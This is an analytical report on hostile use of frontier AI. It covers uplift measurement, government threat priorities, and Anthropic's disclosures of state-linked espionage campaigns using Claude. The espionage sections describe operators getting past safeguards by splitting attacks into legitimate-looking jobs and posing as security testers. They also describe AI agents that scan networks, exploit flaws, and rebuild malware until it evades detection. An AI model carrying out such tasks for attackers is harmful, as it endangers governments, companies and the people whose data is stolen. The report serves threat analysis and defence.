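# Hostile use of advanced AI in war, espionage and terrorism, and how it shapes government security agendas

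## What counts as hostile use of AI and how its effect is measured

Hostile use of AI is the use of AI systems by states, armed groups, criminals or individuals to attack, spy on or coerce others. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that it had disrupted an espionage operation that used its Claude models against Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic links the operation to the Russian state. Three months earlier, the US Department of Commerce had taken two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline through export controls, which are legal limits on giving technology to foreign countries or persons. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, says the department began to lift the controls on 26 June, after progress on safeguards and on the risk of diversion.

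Concern about hostile use rests on the causal claim that a person can do more damage with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) than without it. AI can also cause harm without an attacker, for instance through discrimination or job loss. Those harms require different evidence, because assessing them doesn't involve estimating what an attacker would have achieved without AI.

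### Types of hostile actor

AI helps most where an actor is short of something, and hostile actors are short of different things.

A state intelligence service already has money, trained operators and its own tools, but it is short of time and staff. According to Anthropic, the Russian-linked operators gained speed by automating much of their work, from building tools to sorting stolen data.

State-linked contractors and freelancers are skilled but work in small teams, and their tie to a government is often hard to establish. Anthropic traced a second espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one member of the group was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. AI agents continued their research into software flaws while they were away. Anthropic judged that the material they collected matched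 the priorities of state intelligence, but that is weaker than evidence that a ministry paid for it.

Armed groups tend to lack teachers and specialists, so a chatbot may matter to them mainly as an instructor. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Nigerian jihadist factions had set up dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots, according to Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge-affiliated researcher who interviewed former members and spoke to AFP.

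Criminals want many victims at low cost. ShinyHunters, for example, is a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An individual has no colleagues to help, but one French-speaking activist working alone with Claude took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of the records listed people's political opinions.

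These types used to be easier to tell apart, because a complicated operation suggested a well-funded intelligence service. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. This is a problem for governments, which usually want to know whom they are responding to.

### Uplift and the baseline it needs

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have used. The comparison matters because much of what a chatbot will explain is also in textbooks and within reach of a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

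U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people without AI never succeed, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think that result calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do without it. They also recommend testing the AI by itself, to see whether the human adds anything or just passes on the model's answer.

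The ratio doesn't show the starting point, though. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but few people would respond to them the same way.

Small gains at each step of a plot can add up to a large gain overall. In a hypothetical plot with five steps, all five must succeed, and each has a 50% chance of success regardless of what happened before it. The plot then succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the plot succeeds 7.8% of the time, or about 2.5 times as often.

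Now suppose that one of the five steps is a hard physical one, such as obtaining a restricted material, which succeeds 5% of the time with or without AI. AI still doubles the plot's chance of success, but only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Even an AI that made the other four steps certain could not raise it above 5%. Much of the disagreement about biological weapons is over whether physical steps like this still hold novices back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts regard equipment, regulated materials and complex laboratory procedures as the remaining barriers for novices.

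This arithmetic leaves out retries and changes in the number of attackers. AI may make it easier to retry a failed step, and with two attempts at a 50% step, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. AI may also change how many people try. A hundred plots with a 3.1% chance of success produce about three successes, while two hundred at 7.8% produce about sixteen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to cyberattacks. It starts from a baseline without AI and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. The estimates carry significant uncertainty, but the argument for publishing them is that experts can then identify exactly which number they disagree about.

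The baseline can change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with the technology of about 2023 and comparing it with the riskiest AI models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The choice can determine how dangerous a model appears. Suppose that five models are released in turn, and each makes success at some harmful task 1.2 times as likely as before. No model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth would make success about 2.5 times as likely as it was with the tools available before the first.

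Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, that the British government's AI institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means improvement from one model version to the next. Uplift figures from different documents are therefore not necessarily comparable.

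### Five kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers ask it questions or have it attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The British government has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such tests are fairly cheap, and testers can repeat them on each new model. They can show that a model has an ability, but not that a hostile actor could make use of it or would have failed without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, yet they still describe the effect on real risk as substantially uncertain. Scores can also be too high if the model saw the questions in training, or too low if testers did not give it the right tools. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-teaming,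 in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually ends once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline.

In an uplift trial, researchers give AI to some people but not others, usually at random, and compare their success at the same task. The group without AI provides the baseline. The British institute commissioned one such trial from RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. The differences between the groups in completing a whole attack were mostly too small to rule out chance.

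Random assignment makes this the best design for showing that AI caused a difference, but a trial's result holds for the particular people, models and task tested. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents available in April 2026 solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, with little human guidance. The trial may well have been right about the chatbots of 2025, but by its publication in May 2026 it was a poor guide to what a novice could do. The retest is also limited, because nobody was defending the target systems.

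Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, and the difficulties they collected are mostly practical:

- Real attackers do not volunteer, so students or professionals stand in for them, with different motives and incentives.
- A study has to pick one route to the harmful goal. Finding no uplift on that route does not rule out the others.
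- Companies may update a model, or tighten its refusals, halfway through a study without telling the researchers.
- Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform.
- Members of the control group can cheat, since AI is a browser tab away.

Keeping AI out of a comparison group is getting harder, even when participants are honest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) observes that search engines now have AI built in, so an "internet only" group has access to it too. Trials of dangerous work also have to use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, an example Bengio and colleagues mention. It is uncertain how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task.

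Small samples also make results hard to interpret. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A small trial that finds no significant effect has often failed to detect a real one. Researchers disagree about how to treat borderline results. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want samples large enough to catch a dangerous effect 95% of the time, and lenient corrections when a study tests many hypotheses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is much stricter, setting a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for any new causal claim. The lenient approach suits a company deciding whether to release a model with extra safeguards (measures such as refusals, filters and account bans), while the stricter one seems better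 suited to establishing a fact that others will build on. The same trial could therefore support a government's case for a ban under one approach but not the other.

Provider reports are AI companies' own accounts of misuse on their services. Unlike experiments, they describe real attackers and real victims. But a provider sees only its own service, so it can miss attackers entirely if they run an open-weight model (one whose files are public), as Bengio and colleagues note. The provider also chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Provider reports therefore can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

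Outcomes are often unclear too. Anthropic's statement that intruders at an energy company could control the charging current of customers' electric cars relies on the intruders' own claim. Attackers' identities can also be doubtful, because some used stolen access keys, which made their activity look like that of the keys' owners. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no equivalent operation without AI for comparison. Bengio and colleagues find the same weakness in threat reports generally, because a rise in attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. Yet these reports are often most of the public evidence on state actors, since much of the relevant data is classified.

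In covert tests, officials pose as ordinary users and see what they can get from an AI system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, released one in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* describes how GAO investigators obtained attack plans from four widely used chatbots, in under 12 hours each, although the safeguards reacted every time. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were feasible. The test is good evidence that safeguards on products in daily use can fail, but weaker evidence of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says AI saved time, reducing the work from weeks or months to hours, but it does not describe a second team that did the same work without AI. The test also covered only planning, which is one step in the five-step example.

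Interviews with fighters give the closest view of how an armed group uses AI. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, who described the group's use of AI for tactical planning, weapons support and reviews after missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. A company looking at scattered accounts would struggle to see that a group had organised itself around the tool. Such testimony is rare because, as Juelich explains in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), getting it took almost a decade of work on the case and a great deal of trust. Former members may also misremember, exaggerate or leave things out, and they can only guess how a mission would have gone without a chatbot.

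The evidence is mixed, so people can reasonably disagree about how large the danger is, but governments still have to make decisions about it. Goldstein and Sastry write in *The PPOu Framework* that current approaches to assessing the danger are fragmented, and that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misjudge its likelihood and severity.

### Securitisation

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it that would otherwise meet resistance.

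The theory focuses on four elements. The first is the person who declares the threat, usually a political leader or an official. The second is the thing to be protected, called the referent object, which could be a state, a population or perhaps a power grid. The third is an audience, which must accept the claim. Léonard and Kaunert stress this condition because until the audience agrees, there has only been a "securitising move". The fourth, in Buzan and Wæver's definition as quoted by Stritzel (2007), is a call for urgent and exceptional measures, though later scholars disagree about how exceptional they must be.

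Suppose a minister announces that a new AI model could let foreign hackers shut down hospitals, and bans the model's export the same day. The minister declares the threat, and the hospitals are the referent object. The audience might be parliament, the courts or the company that has to comply. The ban is the exceptional measure. If parliament dismisses the threat and the courts strike down the ban, the minister has made a securitising move that failed.

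The declaration counts as an act. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats the book's comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship, all of which people do by saying the words. It also recommends asking whose security is at stake, because officials often describe a danger as global when it affects some people far more than others.

A securitised threat may still be real. The theory describes the same process whether a government securitises an epidemic that is killing thousands of people or a rumour. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's 2011 statement that "securityness" is a quality "not of threats but of their handling". Whether AI gives hostile actors much uplift is therefore a separate question from how officials came to treat it as a matter of survival.

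## Which threats governments and researchers put first

In recent warnings, Western security agencies put cyberattack first among the hostile uses of AI. Biological weapons also rank high on lists of threats from general-purpose models, although few biological attacks are known. An organisation may leave a threat off its list because the threat falls outside its remit, and not necessarily because it considers the threat minor.

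### Six documents compared

The *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) covers threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. Its short section on AI mostly covers competition with China, which aims to become the leading AI power by 2030. The hostile uses it describes are mostly military. The agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts and could help design weapons and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They mention cyber operations in only one clause. They insist that humans must keep control of the technology.

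The assessment has separate sections on terrorism, cyber and weapons of mass destruction, but none mentions AI. The agencies evidently take these threats seriously but don't claim that AI makes them worse. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. On that reading, the biggest AI threat is that a rival gets ahead, which doesn't require anyone to attack with AI.

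In a joint statement on 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, told business leaders that frontier models would transform both cyberattack and cyber defence. They discussed no other threat and named no hostile country. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may quickly catch up with American models.

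Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, looks ahead to 2028 in both *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review of November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. It also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) adds that the NCSC considers China the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

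The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

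The code also mentions discrimination, privacy and other concerns that developers may need to consider, but signatories have to assess each of the four risks for every model the chapter covers.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by Bengio and colleagues, sorts threats into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks but does not rank them by size. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. Effects on jobs and human autonomy have their own chapters.

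China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the broadest of the six. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and later revised it. The 2024 version covers cyberattacks, "cognitive warfare", discrimination and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable. Its entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons also covers missiles, and the framework lists terrorism among the crimes that AI could assist. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

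The table rates how each document treats AI's part in a threat. "Central" means the threat has its own entry or is a leading judgement. "Mentioned" means it comes up briefly or under another heading. The NCSC column covers the agency's headline judgements on AI.

| Threat | U.S. Intelligence Community | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | NCSC | EU code | International report | Chinese framework (2024) |
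|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Espionage | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Central | Central |
| Conventional weapons | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Terrorism | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
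| Influence operations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Central | Central |
| Loss of human control | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Central | Central | Central |
| Societal harms | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Central |

The gaps in the two cyber agency columns are weak evidence of priorities, since assessing biological weapons is not a cyber agency's job. The American column is more informative because the intelligence agencies cover every kind of threat and could have discussed AI under any of them.

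Espionage is not central to any of the lists, even though companies' reports of spying are among the best public evidence on state use of AI. This is probably because the lists are organised by technique, so stealing documents and shutting down a power station both count as cyber threats.

### Changes since the Bletchley summit

Most of these threats were already on the agenda in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentioned bias, privacy and problems of control.

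Since then, official warnings about cyberattacks have become more urgent. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Its next assessment, in May 2025, covered the period to 2027. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." That December the NCSC argued in a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. By then Britain had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and given it a remit focused on crime and national security.

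US threat assessments have given less prominence to AI-enabled influence operations. The 2024 assessment reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations. The 2026 edition lists influence operations among Russia's tools but does not connect them to AI, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted the absence of disinformation. The EU, by contrast, made manipulation one of its four main risks. Political priorities probably contributed to this large difference between allies, which is hard to explain by evidence alone.

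### Why cyberattacks lead

Hacking ability is relatively easy to measure because the target is software. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. Officials can cite that trend, but measuring a comparable one for biological weapons would require repeated laboratory trials, which are slower and more expensive.

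Cyberattacks are also common, so even a small effect of AI could matter. According to Constantin, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. If AI made such incidents 10% more frequent, Britain would have eight more a year, whereas a 10% increase in an event that happens once in several decades would be impossible to notice.

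Another reason is that cyber agencies already exist and know what they want organisations to do. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies recommend patching faster, tightening access controls and replacing unsupported systems, and acknowledge that these actions "are not new". Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, likewise blames the danger on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new attack methods invented by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

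The NCSC was already campaigning against insecure technology, and in 2025 it called for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to fix the problem stalled. AI has made that campaign more urgent. The government has now allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, and the NCSC plans a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities. An agency that already advocates the remedy has some incentive to emphasise the threat, though this doesn't mean the warnings are wrong.

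AI could end up helping defenders more than attackers. The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. In one pilot that Martin describes, AI found hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems. The main uncertainty is how quickly defenders will act on what they find. An attacker needs only one unpatched system, and hospitals and water companies may depend on old equipment that they can't easily update or replace. Cyberattacks can therefore be the most urgent threat now even if they aren't the worst in the long run.

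### Severity against likelihood

Biological weapons rank high because of how bad an attack could be. A simple way to compare rare disasters with frequent attacks is to multiply the two quantities that matter:

expected harm per year = chance of an attack in a year × harm if it happens

The ranking of threats can depend on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Suppose a country suffers ten small terrorist attacks a year that each kill ten people, for a total of 100 deaths. Suppose it also faces a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an engineered epidemic that would kill five million people. The epidemic's expected toll is 500 deaths a year, so it ranks higher even though it will probably never happen. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 50 and the attacks rank higher.

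The historical record doesn't establish how likely a catastrophic attack is. A decade without one would be 90% likely if the annual chance were 1%, and 99% likely if it were 0.1%, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence for the lower risk. This is why the debate about biological weapons relies so heavily on laboratory trials and tests of AI models.

Severity also matters in ways the formula misses. An infectious disease can do far more harm than the attacker has the resources to do directly, and nobody can recall it. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for a December 2025 cyberattack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people, Constantin reports. But engineers can usually restore a power grid, and most of the harm stops when they do.

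One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any priority. If the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability puts it at the top of the list. Loss of human control over AI ranks higher for the same reason, since some researchers think it could lead to human extinction. People who reject the conclusion may not have a better estimate of the probability, but may think that policy shouldn't depend on very small and very uncertain numbers.

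A second objection is that the formula measures the whole threat, while AI policy should be concerned with the part that AI adds:

harm added by AI = (chance with AI − chance without AI) × harm if it happens

If novices still fail at the physical steps, the difference in the brackets could be close to zero, and AI would then add little harm, however deadly the weapon. But an increase of 1 in 100,000 would add 50 expected deaths a year in the example above, and no experiment of realistic size could detect a change that small.

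Refusing requests for detailed help with dangerous pathogens also inconveniences only a fairly small group of scientists, because few people need such help. Many more people need help finding software flaws, including those who repair them, so refusals there can weaken defence. This seems a good reason for strict safeguards on biology even if cyberattacks are much more likely. The severity argument supports testing and precaution, but it doesn't show that a biological attack is probable, and officials sometimes fail to distinguish between the two claims.

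### Why conventional weapons and everyday terrorism came late

Risk lists for general-purpose models tend to exclude smaller attacks by design. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A stabbing or a homemade bomb doesn't meet that standard, even if a chatbot helped the attacker prepare.

AI also seemed to add little to simple attacks, because they require little skill. The U.S. Intelligence Community considers a lone offender already living in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack there. Its examples include the New Orleans attacker who killed 15 people on New Year's Day 2025 with tactics that the Islamic State group had promoted. AI could still help with planning and choosing a target, and its instructions could give a beginner confidence. Evidence on these points was thin until 2026,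 when Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members and the GAO's covert test of chatbots became public.

Conventional weapons were missing because governments buy them and want AI in their own, so they have little interest in treating military AI as a hazard. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Bletchley process also concentrated on civilian models. Military AI used to be mainly specialised software, such as programs that recognise objects in drone footage, so it was easy to treat as a separate subject. That is harder once a general-purpose model can write software for a weapon.

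Only some lists, therefore, were late to include conventional weapons. The American assessment gives them more attention than any other hostile use, and the Chinese framework already mentioned missiles and terrorism in 2024. Their omission from other lists may still matter, because developers tend to test for the risks that regulators name. Developers have put years of work into biological and cyber tests, but there is much less public testing of whether a model helps someone plan a conventional attack.

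### Confidence, time horizons and public evidence

British intelligence analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, which the NCSC uses for all its assessments and predictions, so a small change of wording can mean a different probability. "Likely" means 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, Horne described a new judgement about attacks on ageing technology in critical infrastructure. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI to exploit known weaknesses in this technology by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* says only "likely" and adds "at scale", so readers of the two accounts could infer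 quite different probabilities.

The American agencies use "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout their assessment, but not in the section on AI. There they write that AI's impact "will increase" and that AI "has the potential" to aid weapons design, without saying how likely either is. The National Interest (2026) praises the assessment's treatment of cyber threats but criticizes it for hedging on specific ongoing operations by adversaries.

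The Five Eyes statement has the shortest horizon and gives no probabilities. It is also hard to check, because the agencies don't specify what should happen within those months. The NCSC's forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack by 2028 is easier to check, although much depends on what "AI-powered" means. The forecast is much easier to fulfil if malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot counts than if the malware has to make its own decisions during the attack. Fulfilling it also wouldn't show that AI gave attackers any uplift, because a ransomware gang could use AI in an attack that would have succeeded anyway.

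Public evidence for the agencies' claims is uneven. The U.S. Intelligence Community cites health data on fentanyl deaths and an Oslo research institute's count of armed conflicts, but in its section on AI it names no source or particular conflict. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies write that adversaries already use AI "to move faster and more effectively", but give no example. Bengio and colleagues cite published research that readers can check.

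British officials offer some public evidence, mainly the rapid growth in the number of software flaws that companies are finding and fixing. Horne pointed out that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. This is reasonable evidence that people can now find flaws faster, but weaker evidence about attacks. Martin notes that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. According to Constantin, most successful attacks in the NCSC's review year still relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and known flaws. Attackers may be using AI to use these methods faster, which would fit the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where the agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing their goals.

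The incident counts are also hard to interpret. According to The Record, Horne said earlier in 2026 that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate of about 200 a year. The annual review counted 80. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, but without an explanation, neither is a good basis for a trend. Neither figure measures how many of the attackers used AI.

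Some of the evidence is secret. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Tech Monitor reports that the British minister Pat McFadden described the 2025 assessment as a declassified intelligence assessment when he presented it. Declassifying an assessment makes its conclusions public, but not necessarily the intercepts or investigations behind them, so the agencies may well have stronger evidence than they can publish.

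## State espionage campaigns run with AI

Most of the public detail about how states spy with frontier models comes from two Anthropic disclosures. In November 2025 the company described a campaign that it attributes to the Chinese state, and in September 2026 it described the Russian-linked operation against Ukrainian and European governments. Both reports come from the model's provider, so they cover what the operators asked Claude to do in much more detail than what happened to the victims.

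### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

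The operators built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, working as agents that could carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The program stored the results, so a campaign could resume days later. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators posed as security professionals testing a client's defences. Anthropic detected the campaign only after it had been running for some time.

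Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Humans chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords on further systems, and which data to take. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

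Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests. That percentage depends on what counts as work, so the company's two examples are easier to interpret. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human spent 5 to 20 minutes.

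If the percentage is roughly right, the same staff could run many more campaigns:

campaigns per operator, compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work automated)

At 80% automation an operator could run five times as many campaigns, and at 90% ten times as many. The real gain is probably smaller, because operators had to catch Claude's mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. If checking added 10% of the original workload, the gain at 80% automation would fall to about 3.3 times. More campaigns also don't mean proportionally more stolen secrets, since most of the 30 targets have no confirmed intrusion.

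The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. What it added was a way to have AI operate them together.

### Outside doubts and Anthropic's later evidence

Security specialists criticised the disclosure within days, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. They mainly complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their networks. A specialist who uses the name djnn pointed out that Anthropic also didn't name the tools or say what information the group took, so outsiders could verify very little.

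The Stack contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which did publish such traces for another group that researchers believe is linked to China. Volexity could study the attacks but had to infer that the group used AI, partly from the pace of its campaigns and from its "nonsensical decisions". Anthropic, which could see the use of AI directly, knew less about the attacks in its own case.

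Other critics questioned how autonomous the campaign was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had probably inflated its claim and played down the human role. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also describes disagreement about this. Anthropic didn't help its case by first writing that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", which reduced the claimed speed by a factor of hundreds at least.

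Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. He told a US senator alarmed by the news that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules to hold back their competitors. LeCun worried that fear of such attacks would lead governments to regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

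Anthropic supplied some of the missing detail seven months later. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, used 30 known attack techniques, and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The paper partly answers djnn's question about tools, but its authors work for Anthropic and don't identify the victims.

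The critics mostly question how much Anthropic proved and how it described the AI's role. Their objections give much less reason to doubt that a campaign took place, and The Stack itself considered it quite conceivable that attackers would automate such tools. It seems reasonable to accept that a capable group used Claude to break into several organisations, but to treat the 80–90% figure as one company's estimate.

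### The September 2026 report and its Russian case

Anthropic's next major disclosure was much broader. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another

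The actors misused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos-class models except in one distillation case, so the cases can't show what attackers could do with the strongest models. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. This time the company published indicators of compromise for several operations, as its critics had asked.

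Anthropic calls the Russian-linked group GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments consider part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group had only scanned or that appeared only in its plans. Confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology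 authority.

The group repeatedly targeted drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering that system and recovered its parts list, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. This information would be useful to a country at war with Ukraine, which is one reason the link to the Russian state is plausible.

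To reach targets that were harder to attack directly, the group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used this access to try to infect guests' devices. It was particularly interested in guests connected to Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, so there is outside evidence for this part of the operation, though not necessarily for the AI's role in it.

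Most unusually, GTG-20006 used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. Spies typically build custom tools, use them until security companies learn to recognise them, and then have to replace them. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products were detecting its tools. When a product detected the malware, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested it until no product did.

If this works reliably, detecting a piece of malware no longer slows the attacker down much. Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how many attempts a rebuild took. New code may hide a file from a scanner, but the attacker still has to log in to accounts, move between systems and copy data, and defenders can watch for that behaviour.

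The table compares how humans and AI divided the work in the two campaigns.

| Task | Chinese campaign, 2025 | Russian-linked operation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Humans | Humans |
| Surveying networks | AI, with little guidance | AI, which also compiled lists of people to deceive by email |
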